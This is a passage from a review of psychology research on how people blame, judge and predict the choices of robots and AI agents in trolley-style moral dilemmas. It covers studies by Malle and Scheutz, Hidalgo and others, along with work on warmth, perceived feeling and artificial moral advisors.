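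Some of the researchers' own results count somewhat against the idea that robots get no sympathy because they seem not to feel. Japanese participants rated robots' capacity to feel at 3.5 on a ten-point scale, while Americans rated it at 2.2. If the idea were right, Japanese participants should have been more forgiving than Americans of a robot that did nothing, but they were not. However, both ratings were low, and the researchers did not test this link directly.

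The difference is also small. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans in which the combined effect of agent and decision on blame averaged 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The effect was 0.15 in their own chute experiment, and among the Americans alone, the extra blame for a robot that did nothing was not statistically significant.

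A similar pattern appeared when the machine only gave advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robot advisers more than human ones overall. The evidence for this difference was very strong when the adviser recommended doing nothing, and inconclusive when it recommended acting.

### When the death is the means

In the original mine story, the single miner's death is supposed to be a side effect. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that the train slows because it hits the miner. This gives it the structure of the footbridge case, though nobody has to push anyone. When responses about the man and the robot were combined, 36% of participants called it wrong to divert the train and 16% called it wrong to do nothing. Average blame was 42 for diverting the train and 22 for doing nothing. Whether the agent was a man or a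 robot made no detectable difference.

So people may stop making exceptions for robots when the victim is used as a means to save others. But each version of the story had only about 50 participants, and the new text also put more emphasis on the lives the agent could save. More troublingly, Scheutz and Malle suggest that slightly ambiguous wording in the 2015 experiment may have led participants to judge two different acts. They may have thought that the repairman used the miner to stop the train, but that the robot killed him as a side effect.

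*Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2016) compared the two kinds of killing in one experiment. The 328 participants read about a runaway trolley heading for five workers in a metal plant. An agent could stop it by pressing a button. In one version, the button dropped a container with a worker standing on it. In the other, it released a worker's safety belt, so that his body and tools would stop the trolley. The agent was a man called Cyril, an automated system called MARK21, or a humanoid robot from 2050 called Keido, which "perceives, thinks, feels and makes decisions like a human".

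Before learning what the agent did, participants said what it should do. The share who said it should sacrifice the worker was 70% for Cyril, 74% for Keido and 75% for MARK21, which is no reliable difference. The way the worker would die mattered far more, with 83% favouring the sacrifice when his death was a side effect and 62% when it was the means. Once participants knew the decision, they judged the agents differently. They rated the sacrifice as more right than doing nothing for both machines, but not reliably so for the man.

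Keido has feelings in the story and MARK21's description mentions none, yet participants preferred the sacrifice equally with both. This suggests that a machine's capacity to feel makes little difference to such judgments, though participants may not have accepted Keido's description. A separate group of 32 students rated how well each agent could tell right from wrong on a seven-point scale, and Keido scored 3.3, close to MARK21's 2.9 and well below Cyril's 4.6. Hristova and Grinberg think that people probably expect machines with few moral values to decide by calculation, but they did not ask anyone to predict what the machines would do. The machines' stories were also set in 2050, while Cyril's had no particular year, so the futuristic setting might explain some of the difference between the machines and Cyril.

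The blame ratings do not match those in the mine studies at all. Participants blamed Keido least, whatever it did, and blamed MARK21 about as much as they blamed the man. Hristova and Grinberg suggest that when a machine seems to have too little moral agency, people shift responsibility to its designers.

### The drunk boaters and the fisherman

In all these stories, the utilitarian choice is to act and the alternative is to do nothing. People who blame a robot for doing nothing might want it to save the most lives, or they might think a rescue machine that fails to act is useless. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) removed this ambiguity by making both options rescues. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two who caused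 the accident.

In their first study, 216 Finnish participants rated their moral approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. Approval of the robot was one point lower when it saved the two drunk boaters than when it saved the fisherman. For the human, the difference was about a third of a point and not statistically significant. In this study, people objected to a utilitarian choice more when a robot made it, the opposite of what the usual summary of the mine experiments suggests.

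The researchers then put the robot version on the website of Yleisradio, Finland's public broadcaster, where about 19,000 people answered. Respondents rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman 6.3 out of 7, and of saving the drunk boaters 2.9. When an engine failure had caused the crash and everyone was innocent, they rated saving two people 5.1 and saving one 4.9. If they had wanted robots to maximise lives saved, that gap should have been larger. However, every respondent saw the version with the drunk boaters first, which may have kept their attention on fault.

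Sundvall and colleagues ran seven controlled experiments with 3,752 participants. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, the pattern reversed, and people preferred the utilitarian rescue from a robot. The researchers conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation, whether that is saving more lives or protecting the innocent. The largest differences between robots and humans came when the agent made the worst choice available. This could also explain the mine results, if participants there saw letting four people die as the robot's failure to do its job. But it does not explain the choice between one innocent person and one guilty one, where participants overwhelmingly preferred to save the innocent person and the type of lifeguard made no reliable difference.

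### Creepy robots

Robots that look almost human tend to make people uneasy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. In an earlier study, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues had shown participants robot faces and found that participants judged the decisions of such robots as less moral, whichever option they chose. Malle and Scheutz had found that a humanlike appearance made people treat a robot more like a human, so the two results were hard to reconcile.

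Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, tried again with photographs of whole bodies. Each of 624 participants saw either a human or one of four real robots, then rated how moral its decisions were in several dilemmas like the footbridge case. Participants rated utilitarian decisions as less moral when they came from the two creepiest robots than from the human or a more likeable robot. They rated decisions *not* to sacrifice anyone as more moral when they came from the creepy robots. This is roughly the opposite of what happened in the mine, where people were hardest on machines that did nothing.

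Laakasuo thinks the main reason is the dilemma. Throwing a switch is a milder act than pushing someone to their death, and people may want robots to do the first but not the second. The statistical evidence is thin. The p-values for the main contrasts were between .02 and .05, and much of the effect came from the second-creepiest robot, which looked mechanical. A second study with computer-generated faces and 221 visitors to a Finnish library found no effect of the agent. Laakasuo had expected this, because those faces do not reliably make people uneasy.

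In the first of the two studies, unusually for this literature, participants rated the agent's mind before they judged its decisions. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the pattern, while adjusting for creepiness removed it for utilitarian decisions. This counts against perceived mind as the explanation, but less against perceived feeling, because Laakasuo averaged all 17 questions about the mind into one score. If seeming able to plan and seeming able to feel pushed judgments in opposite directions, the average could hide both effects.

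### Harsher on the AI whatever it does

Zhang, Wu, Yu and Xu found a different pattern again in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reports three experiments with 626 Chinese undergraduates in total. In the first, 195 students read that either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" had diverted a trolley from five people toward one, or had left it alone. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and blamed the AI more (44 against 32). It made no difference which choice the AI had made. The students did not rate its behaviour as less permissible or more wrong, so even here the penalty appeared on only two of four measures.

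The difference between agents disappeared in the second experiment, which used the footbridge case. Students thought pushing the man was much worse than doing nothing, and equally so for a human and an AI. The researchers suggest that pushing someone provokes such strong emotion that people pay little attention to who did it, whereas the calmer switch case lets them consider whether a machine should make the decision. They acknowledge that this is speculation, because they did not measure emotion or any other mental process.

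In the third experiment, 236 students judged both cases. The extra blame for the AI did not return, but the students found its behaviour less permissible than the human's in the trolley case (50 against 59), a difference not found in the earlier experiments. The researchers describe these results as consistent with the first two experiments, but a penalty that appears on different measures in different experiments is weak evidence of a general aversion to AI making moral decisions.

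Nationality alone doesn't explain the conflict with the mine studies well. The Japanese students tested by Komatsu and colleagues showed the same pattern of blame as Americans, and none of these experiments gave the same story to both Chinese and American participants. Excluding people who refuse to blame machines can't explain the conflict either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report no such exclusions, and if anything, the zeros from people who refused would have lowered the AI's average blame.

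The label may matter more. "Repair robot" suggests a body and a job in the mine, while "artificial intelligence program" suggests neither. In the 2016 experiments, the agent called an AI also did not produce the same pattern of responses as the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz suspected that most people had no clear picture of an AI at the time and relied on general ideas of right and wrong. That would explain why the Chinese students did not single out an AI that did nothing, but not why they blamed the AI more overall.

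The sample sizes probably explain a good deal. A study needs about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the average in the American series. With 195 students, Zhang, Wu and colleagues were more likely than not to miss an effect of that size, so their failure to find one is weak evidence against it. The original mine experiments, with fewer than 160 people each, had even less chance of detecting it. When an experiment that small produces a clear result, chance has often exaggerated the effect, which may be why later studies never reproduced the gap between 49% and 13%.

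## Asking people to predict an AI's choice

People can blame a robot for letting four miners die even if they never expected it to, so their blame doesn't show what they expected. Zhang, Chen and Xu asked about expectations directly in four studies with 804 participants in total, and found that people thought an AI was more likely than a human to make the utilitarian choice. This is the most direct evidence for the second link of the three-link hypothesis, that people expect calculating choices from machines.

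The third and fourth studies repeated the comparison with impersonal dilemmas, in which the agent does harm at a distance, for example by throwing a switch, and personal ones, in which the agent harms someone directly, as on the footbridge. Psychologists call a personal dilemma high-conflict when there are also strong reasons to do the harm. In a standard example, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and only smothering the baby would save the rest. People thought the AI was more likely to choose the sacrifice in both types of dilemma, and the personal ones are the better test.

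People could expect an AI to be more utilitarian than a human and still expect it to refuse to smother the baby. For example, they might give the AI a 40% chance of doing so and a human a 25% chance.

### Warmth, competence and feeling

Zhang, Chen and Xu collected ratings of warmth and competence in their second study to explore whether these impressions contributed to the difference in predictions. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, writing that AI was rated as more competent and less warm than humans.

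The two impressions suggest different explanations. A competent agent can compare five deaths with one without panicking, and an agent without warmth may not mind killing the one. Only the explanation from warmth has much to do with the hypothesis, and even warmth is about perceived intentions rather than feeling. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports, from nine studies, that people see an AI as warmer when it pursues interests aligned with human ones. An AI could meet that description without feeling anything, and someone with strong feelings, such as a jealous rival, can still wish a person harm.

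Warmth and feeling usually go together in humans, since kindness tends to involve some feeling for the person who receives it. Warmth is therefore a reasonable stand-in for feeling when the agent is a person, but a poorer one when it is a machine. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which giving a chatbot a warmer style did not automatically make people credit it with more moral emotion. A low warmth rating for an AI might mean that people doubt it can feel, or just that they distrust the company that built it.

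### Emotion as a brake

The idea that an agent without emotion would only count lives draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to the theory, when people judge a sacrifice, a fast, automatic emotional response against the harm competes with slower, controlled reasoning that favours the better total outcome. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* applies the theory to the two standard cases. Turning the train provokes little emotion, so reasoning usually decides the judgment. Pushing a man off a footbridge provokes a negative response that is usually strong enough to override the reasoning, perhaps because the harm is more intentional, more direct or requires physical force.

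If people think AI lacks this emotional restraint, their predictions for AI and for humans should differ more in the footbridge case than in the switch case, where emotion barely restrains humans. Zhang, Chen and Xu also found a difference in impersonal dilemmas, and a lack of restraint does not explain that very well. Something else, such as a belief that computers maximise whatever they can count, probably contributes.

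The main criticism of Greene's theory is that emotion may not have to come before the judgment. People may recognise that pushing the man uses him as a means, judge this to be wrong, and feel horror because they have judged it wrong. On that view, the horror motivates people to act on their verdict, but they would have reached the same verdict without it. The evidence for emotion's influence is also less direct than it can look, because some researchers infer what an emotion does in the moment by comparing people who are prone to it with people who are not. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* objects that there is very little evidence that a lasting disposition and a passing emotion affect moral judgment in comparable ways.

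This dispute matters for machines because a refusal can come from principle as well as from revulsion. A chess program never moves a rook diagonally, though it feels no revulsion at the move, and a machine without feelings could be just as strict about killing. People who infer that a machine will push the man because it feels nothing are assuming that only feeling holds people back.

### What people infer from a refusal

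Many people seem to assume something like this about other humans. In the first two studies in *Judging those who judge* (Rom, Weiss and Conway, 2017), participants rated people who refused to cause harm for a better outcome as warmer but less competent than people who were willing to. In two further studies, participants judged how emotional the decisions seemed and how much reasoning they seemed to involve. Differences in perceived emotion statistically accounted for the difference in warmth, and differences in perceived reasoning accounted for the difference in competence.

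Their fourth study is the closest to the question about AI because it reversed the task: participants learned how someone makes decisions and had to predict the choice. They predicted that emotional decision-makers would refuse to cause harm and those who relied on reasoning would accept it. In a fifth study, participants preferred a paediatrician who had refused to cause harm but a hospital manager who had accepted it, so they did not simply think worse of people who would make the sacrifice.

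This inference is based on human decision-makers, so it may not extend to AI. Deciding without emotion is different from being unable to feel it, so people may not treat a machine as just the extreme case of a decision-maker who relies on reasoning. A surgeon who puts her feelings aside during an operation still has them, and people may expect them to stop her at some point. They may think a machine has no such limit, or they may expect its designers to have built one in.

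### A cute avatar at the switch

If coldness makes people expect a sacrifice, a warmer machine should seem less likely to make one. Zhang and Liu (2026) tested this in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, although their main interest was childlike features. In three experiments, Chinese university students first said what they would do in the switch case themselves, a step Zhang and Liu took from Zhang, Chen and Xu. The students then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely another decision-maker was to turn the trolley. Some read about a track worker with a childlike name (Liu Guoguo) or an ordinary one (Liu Guo). Others saw a photograph of a babyfaced or mature-looking person, and others saw a more or less cute avatar representing an AI.

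| Decision-maker | Predicted chance of sacrifice, childlike version | Predicted chance of sacrifice, plainer version | Variation in predictions linked to the student's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker known by name (205 students) | 60 | 69 | 18% |
| Person shown in a photograph (307 students) | 55 | 68 | 11% |
| AI shown as an avatar (346 students) | 63 | 72 | 2% |

The cute avatar lowered predictions by 9 points, and students rated it warmer than the plainer one, but the mediation analysis goes against the idea that warm machines seem less calculating. For each extra point of warmth on a seven-point scale, measured by asking how kind, friendly and sincere the avatar seemed, students rated the sacrifice about 2 points *more* likely. Warmth alone would therefore have made them think the cute avatar slightly more likely to turn the trolley. The photographs produced the same pattern.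 Students also found the babyfaced person a little more empathetic, but ratings of empathy did not consistently explain the predictions either.

This seems to contradict Rom and colleagues, who found that people see those who refuse as warmer, but the inference may not be reversible. People who watch a man refuse to kill may conclude that he is warm, but if they are told only that he is warm, they may expect him to save five lives. Students who liked the avatar may also have expected it to choose as they would, since 60% of that group would have turned the trolley.

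Zhang and Liu suspect that childlike figures seem passive. The utilitarian choice in the switch case requires action, so students who predicted that the cute avatar would leave the switch alone may have thought it respected the rule against killing, or thought it was too timid to act. Students did find the cute avatar less serious, but this accounted for only about 1 of the 9 points, and the evidence for even that was marginal. Zhang and Liu also did not check whether students took the avatar for an autonomous AI or for a picture with a human operator behind it. Warmth might affect predictions differently in the footbridge case, where saving the five means attacking somebody.

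We may learn more about folk theories of AI from the last column of the table than from the avatars. Students who would have turned the trolley themselves tended to predict that others would too, but this tendency was much weaker when the decision-maker was an AI. They seem to have modeled other people, but not the AI, on themselves. This comparison and the next are informal because different students took part in each experiment. Averaged over both versions and without adjusting for the students' own choices, the predictions were 67 for the named worker, 62 for the person in the photograph and 68 for the AI. A proper comparison would randomly assign students to a human or an AI, which these experiments did not do, but the averages give little reason to expect a large gap in the switch case.

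### Two meanings of "cold"

People who call AI cold can mean that it counts every life equally, or that it doesn't care about anyone. The two meanings are easy to confuse, though people often intend the first as praise. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) collected comments on the use of AI in decisions such as criminal sentencing. One participant expected a fair sentence because AI "eliminates human emotion", while another objected to being judged by something with no moral compass or compassion. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 interview study about who should receive a donated kidney, some participants welcomed AI's objectivity, while others found its possible lack of empathy frightening when lives were at stake. An interviewee in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) combined both meanings, describing the AI as "simply a soulless machine that mathematically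 calculates how many people" are worth saving.

Impartiality and indifference lead to different predictions. Let *w* be the weight that an agent gives to each life. An impartial agent uses the same positive *w* for everybody, so five lives count for 5*w*, one life counts for *w*, and the agent turns the train. For an agent that cares about nobody, *w* is zero, so five lives count for no more than one and the agent has no reason of its own to prefer either track. Indifference would remove an objection to killing the one person but give the agent no reason to save the five. People who expect an uncaring computer to turn the train must therefore be assuming something more, most likely that somebody gave it the goal of saving lives.

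Myers and Everett draw a related distinction within utilitarianism. Instrumental harm is harming an innocent person to bring about a greater good. Impartial beneficence is giving everyone's welfare equal weight, with no priority for one's own family or friends. A person can accept either without the other. For example, a charity donor who treats strangers abroad like neighbours may refuse to push someone off a bridge to save others, and a gangster may sacrifice a bystander to save five of his own men.

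Zhang, Chen and Xu measured expectations about sacrificial choices, and Zhang and Liu did the same for the avatars. The answers are compatible with both meanings of "cold". The warmth ratings come closer to measuring whether the machine seems to care, but they don't show whether it seems impartial. Researchers could distinguish the two meanings by asking people whether a rescue robot that can reach only one boat would save its owner or two strangers, a choice that doesn't involve killing anyone. Someone who thinks the robot is impartial should predict that it will save the strangers, whereas someone who thinks it cares about nobody would need to know its instructions before making a prediction.

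### Named chatbots and other values

Like Zhang, Chen and Xu, Myers and Everett found that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions. But there appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people predicted how both a named chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a human would choose in a dilemma. *A moral Turing test* comes closest. It tested whether people could distinguish human judgments on 60 moral scenarios from those of models in the GPT-3.5 family. Guessing the source draws on ideas about how a machine would judge, but participants saw the answer before they guessed and might have recognized its source from the wording alone.

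Predictions about fairness, loyalty and care also seem to be missing. This is a serious gap because a trolley problem offers only two options, and most moral conflicts have nothing to do with killing one person to save five. A manager who wonders whether an AI would report a friend's false expense claim could learn little from what people expect it to do in a trolley problem. The same is true for a daughter who wonders whether it would put her father's wish to live at home ahead of his safety.

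*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) hints at what such studies might find. It concerns AI that enforces existing moral rules instead of resolving dilemmas, and people thought AI suited the job because it lacks ulterior motives. They were judging what they would accept, not predicting a choice, but their reasoning differs from the reasoning about trolleys. People may expect an AI with no interests of its own to stick to a rule that a human would bend for a bribe or a friend. The same person might then expect an AI to push a man off a footbridge and also to refuse to overlook a colleague's padded expenses.

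## Changing a machine's described mind

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo varied how they described the mind of a machine called Alice to see whether people would judge her actions differently. Their experiment grew out of a much larger project on how people judge machines.

### Outcomes and intentions

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 80 experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Participants read about an action by either a person or a machine, such as digging through a hidden grave with an excavator, crashing a car or discriminating against job applicants. In most scenarios, they then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional the action was. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

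Intention alone explained at most 2% of the variation in wrongness ratings, for humans as well as machines. The scenarios included both good and bad deeds, and intention makes a good deed better and a bad deed worse, so its effects can offset each other. When an action did harm, intention mattered more for humans than for machines. For a very harmful action (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), full intention rather than none raises the predicted wrongness rating by about 0.25 for a human and about 0.07 for a machine.

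When a falling tree caused a crash, people tended to treat it as bad luck for a human driver but as something closer to an error by a self-driving car. They also thought the car had acted more intentionally than the human. But people condemned a biased human more than a biased algorithm, and gave a human more credit for correcting a bias. Hidalgo and colleagues therefore add a second principle, that people see human actions as clearly intended or clearly unintended, and machine actions as somewhere in between.

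They also suggest that judging machines by outcomes explains why people seem to prefer utilitarian machines. This is plausible, since anyone who looks only at outcomes will mind four deaths more than one. But when they repeated the mine experiment by Malle and colleagues with 200 online participants, the difference between judgments of the human and the robot was slight and not statistically significant. A later version, in which the agent and the potential victim were related, produced a stronger effect.

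Hidalgo and colleagues admit that the model has another weakness. It treats harm and intention as inputs and wrongness as the result, which they call a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who make it think is untrue. The same people rated all three, and whether the agent was a human or a machine affected every rating. A reader outraged by a self-driving car may rate the crash as more harmful *because* she is outraged. The model can show that the ratings are related differently for humans and machines, but it can't show that people first work out the harm and then decide how wrong the action was.

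In the book's model, people judge a very harmful action by a machine more harshly when it is intentional, though intention matters much less than it does for a human. Hidalgo therefore goes too far in *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, his Scientific American article for a general audience, when he calls intent "irrelevant" to how people judge machines.

### Five versions of Alice

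Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo thought that people use different standards for machines and humans, perhaps because machines seem to have different minds. If so, people should judge a machine more as they would judge a human when it is described as having a more human mind.

The researchers recruited 719 people in the United Kingdom and kept the answers of 625, after removing those who failed an attention check or gave the same number every time. Everyone read about an agent called Alice, who was human for 118 participants and one of four machines for the other 507. The machine descriptions differed by only a few words and covered every combination of high or low agency and high or low experience.

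Participants rated Alice's mental capacities and then judged her actions in nine scenarios, most of them from the book. In one, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. In others, she plagiarises song lyrics, gives women smaller pay rises than men, or cleans a bathroom floor with an old national flag. For each scenario, participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her action was.

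Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo then fitted equations that predict wrongness (*W*) from harm (*H*) and intention (*I*), with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Human: *W* = 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI* + 0.161
- Low-agency machine: *W* = 0.38*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.198
- High-agency machine: *W* = 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI* + 0.198

The number before *H* is the weight of harm when the action was completely unintended, and the number before *I* is the weight of intention when the action did no harm. The *HI* term adds extra wrongness when an action is both harmful and intended. The equation for the low-agency machine has no *HI* term, so a given amount of harm adds the same wrongness whether or not the machine intended it.

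A serious accident might have a harm value of 0.8 and an intention value of 0.1. For the human, the harm term is then 0.163, the intention term is 0.037 and the term for their combination is 0.018. Adding these to the constant of 0.161 gives a predicted wrongness of about 0.38. The table compares this accident with an equally harmful action that is almost fully intentional.

| Predicted wrongness (0–1) | Accident (*H* = 0.8, *I* = 0.1) | Deliberate act (*H* = 0.8, *I* = 0.9) |
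|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| High-agency machine | 0.42 | 0.79 |

In both columns, the high-agency machine is much closer to the human than the low-agency machine is. So describing a machine as having more agency makes people forgive its accidents more readily and condemn its deliberate harm more strongly, as they do with humans.

The same is true across the whole range of harm and intention. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo measured the distance between two equations as the volume between their surfaces, which amounts to the average gap in predicted wrongness. By that measure, the equation for the low-agency machine is about 0.07 from the human's, compared with about 0.03 for the high-agency machine.

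In this experiment, describing Alice as having more agency led people to judge it more like a human, but describing it as more able to feel had no robust effect of this kind. This fits poorly with the three-link hypothesis, because if a perceived lack of feeling also explained why people judge machines differently, they should have judged a machine with feelings more like a human.

Agency affected people's judgments of machines but explained little of the variation in them. Harm and intention accounted for 27.0% of the variation in how wrong people thought the machines' actions were, and adding agency and experience raised this to only 27.6%. For the human Alice, harm and intention alone accounted for 51%. People's judgments of machines seem to depend heavily on something other than the outcome and the description of the machine's mind.

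Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo point out that a marketing team could reword a product's description to influence how the public judges its mistakes. Going by the table, a company whose delivery robot had injured someone would benefit from emphasising the robot's agency if the injury was accidental, but from calling the robot a simple machine if the injury seemed intentional.

### Which feelings, and what kind of agency?

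The result for feeling depends on what participants took "feeling" to mean. To check that the descriptions had worked, the researchers asked whether Alice could feel afraid, was aware of things and had a personality. None of these would obviously make a machine refuse to push a man off a footbridge. A machine might be terrified of being switched off and still be willing to kill. Feelings such as pity, guilt or horror at the act could more plausibly stop it. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo suggest that future studies look separately at guilt, regret and remorse, which might affect moral judgments as agency did.

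Awareness is also an odd measure of feeling as distinct from thinking, because the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues found that consciousness was tied almost equally to experience and agency.

The check on agency raises a more serious problem because its questions covered self-restraint, memory and telling right from wrong. Self-restraint and telling right from wrong have more to do with conscience than with calculation, and Weisman and colleagues would put both under "heart", not "mind". So the experiment may show that people treat a machine more like a human when it seems to know right from wrong, rather than when it seems better at planning.

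That reading fits the accident in the table rather well. When a careful driver hits a pedestrian, people can assume that she was trying not to hurt anyone and excuse her because her intentions were good. A machine that can't tell right from wrong has no good intentions, so people can judge it only by the pedestrian's injury. If the machine seems to know right from wrong, people can excuse it for the same reason they excuse the driver. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary conscience and planning separately.

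Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo offer another explanation for why Alice's feelings had no effect. In every scenario, Alice did something to others rather than having something done to her. Her feelings might well have mattered more in stories where somebody damaged or mistreated her.

In the survey of real AI systems by Ladak and colleagues, by contrast, perceived feeling mattered about as much as agency. But Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo randomly assigned the descriptions, so their experiment is better evidence about cause. It is only one experiment in one country, though, with about 127 people reading each description of a machine. Participants may also have reported that Alice could feel because the text had just told them so, without believing it firmly enough to change their verdicts.

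### Judging by outcomes and expecting a choice

Hidalgo and colleagues describe the standard people use to judge machines, which is different from the standard people think machines use. This research therefore doesn't show that people think machines care only about outcomes. A football club's owners, for example, may fire a manager over a run of bad results even though they know he cares about fair play and the welfare of his young players.

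The stories about Alice provide little evidence about the choices people expect from a machine, because most do not involve a choice between saving more people and respecting a rule. The closest is a story about a tsunami approaching a town of 10,000 people. Alice can save half of the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. She tries to save everyone, and the attempt fails. On average, either option would save 5,000 people, so even a participant who was convinced that machines only count lives would have had no reason to expect one choice over the other.

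The equations could still help explain some of the results from the mine. If people judge a simple machine mostly by the harm that follows, they may judge a mechanical-looking robot unusually harshly for letting four miners die, because its reasons for doing nothing count for little. This explanation doesn't require people to have predicted anything about the robot. But it goes beyond the evidence for the equations, because none of the nine stories compared killing somebody with letting others die.

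### When one description changes two beliefs

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults that measured how much describing one mental capacity of an AI changes beliefs about another. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Autonomy here means the capacity to govern oneself, which is close to agency, and sentience means the capacity to sense and feel.

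In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion can turn itself on whenever it likes and that one day, after a cool breeze, it decides to stop doing calculations and read about wind. Others read that Corion can't turn itself on or act independently. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated its autonomy at 75 and the second at 12. The first group also rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than the second did, although the description of its autonomy was meant to leave out feeling.

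The second experiment varied the description of Corion's feelings. Participants who read that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze rated its sentience at 69, compared with 6 among those who read that it felt nothing. They also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. Many readers seem to infer autonomy from feeling, which is consistent with an earlier pilot survey in which people included free will and human-like intelligence among the capacities they associated with sentience.

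In the last two experiments, everyone read about both capacities, so a participant might learn that Corion has feelings but cannot act independently. The unintended effects became much smaller but did not disappear. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, the description of autonomy accounted for about 62% of the variation in perceived autonomy and the description of sentience for 4%, with each figure setting aside the effect of the other description. Anyone who wants to change only one belief about a machine should therefore describe both capacities.

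Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo specified both agency and feeling for each machine version of Alice, which should have limited how much people inferred one from the other. Any remaining inference of this kind would probably have worked against their result. If the machine with feelings had also seemed to have more agency, people should have judged it more like a human for that reason alone, but feeling had no robust effect.

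Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI might harm people, including future generations, but not what Corion would do in a dilemma. Describing Corion as sentient increased the perceived threat in one experiment and made no difference in two others. If people think a lack of feeling makes machines ruthless, one might instead expect the description to ease their fears. Describing Corion as autonomous increased the perceived threat slightly in all three experiments that tested this.

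This is only loose evidence about moral choices. The questions were about robots and AI in general, and a person might reasonably not generalize from one AI with feelings to the rest. Corion's enjoyment of a breeze is also no better a reason than Alice's fear to expect mercy. And feelings can make a machine seem dangerous, since one that can feel pleasure might also feel resentment.

### Experiments that come close

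No one appears to have published an experiment that changes what people believe about a machine's feelings and then measures what they expect it to do in a sacrificial dilemma. Some researchers have made machines seem more able to feel, but they studied whether people would then accept the machines' moral decisions, not what people expected those decisions to be.

The experiment with Keido, the robot that feels like a human, comes closer, because participants said in advance what he should do. Hristova and Grinberg first reported answers from 159 people in *Should Robots Kill?*. In the version where the worker's death is the means of saving the others, 73% said that Keido should sacrifice him, 73% said the same of MARK21, the automated system with no described feelings, and 57% said it of the man. These differences were not statistically reliable, so they don't establish that people apply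 a special rule to machines, whether or not the machines feel. In the full sample of 328, published a year later, the figures were 60% for Keido, 65% for MARK21 and 60% for the man.

Keido's feelings might still have affected what people thought he *would* do, but nobody asked them about that. Keido and MARK21 also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of feelings, since Keido looks and thinks like a human and MARK21 is a management system for a metal plant.

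A more recent experiment examined how a chatbot's moral choices affect the feelings people attribute to it. PsyPost reports that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat about stress with an AI chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. It then responded to a moral dilemma by either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm. Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion, such as concern and sympathy, to the chatbot that accepted the harm.

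This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts and of what Rom and colleagues found for humans, who seemed warmer when they refused to cause harm. Lianshan Zhang suggests that participants may have understood the chatbot's answer as concern for saving as many lives as possible. The difference was small, and the wording of the chatbot's scripted explanation may have affected how caring it seemed. Still, the result is consistent with the study of cute avatars, in which students who found an AI warmer thought it slightly more likely to turn the trolley. If people see the sacrifice as caring, giving a machine more feeling could make them expect it to make that choice more often.

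The fourth study by Rom and colleagues asked participants to predict the choices of emotional and reasoning people, and its design could be adapted to machines. Researchers could tell all participants that a machine plans well and knows that killing is wrong, and tell only half of them that it would feel guilt and horror if it killed someone. All participants would then estimate how likely the machine was to divert the train and how likely it was to push the man off the footbridge.

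If people think emotion acts as a brake, the half who read about guilt should expect the machine to push the man off the footbridge much less often, with a smaller drop for the switch. If they think the machine just does what its engineers told it to, the description of guilt should change neither prediction. Another group could read that the machine feels nothing but that its designers have forbidden it to kill. If that group expected it not to push the man, they would be relying on a rule rather than emotion to restrain it.

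## Artificial moral advisors

Many people already ask chatbots for personal advice. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that recommends what a person should do in an ethical decision and leaves the person to do it. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom to find out what advice people expect from such a system and how much they trust it. They preregistered all four studies, publicly recording their plans before collecting data.

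### The same advice under two labels

In the first study, 1,008 participants each read two dilemmas. In one, killing someone was the means of saving others. The character had to decide either whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it, or whether to crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a deadly pile-up. In the other, the death was a side effect. The character had to decide either whether to redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one person, or whether to move oxygen on a damaged submarine away from someone unconscious.

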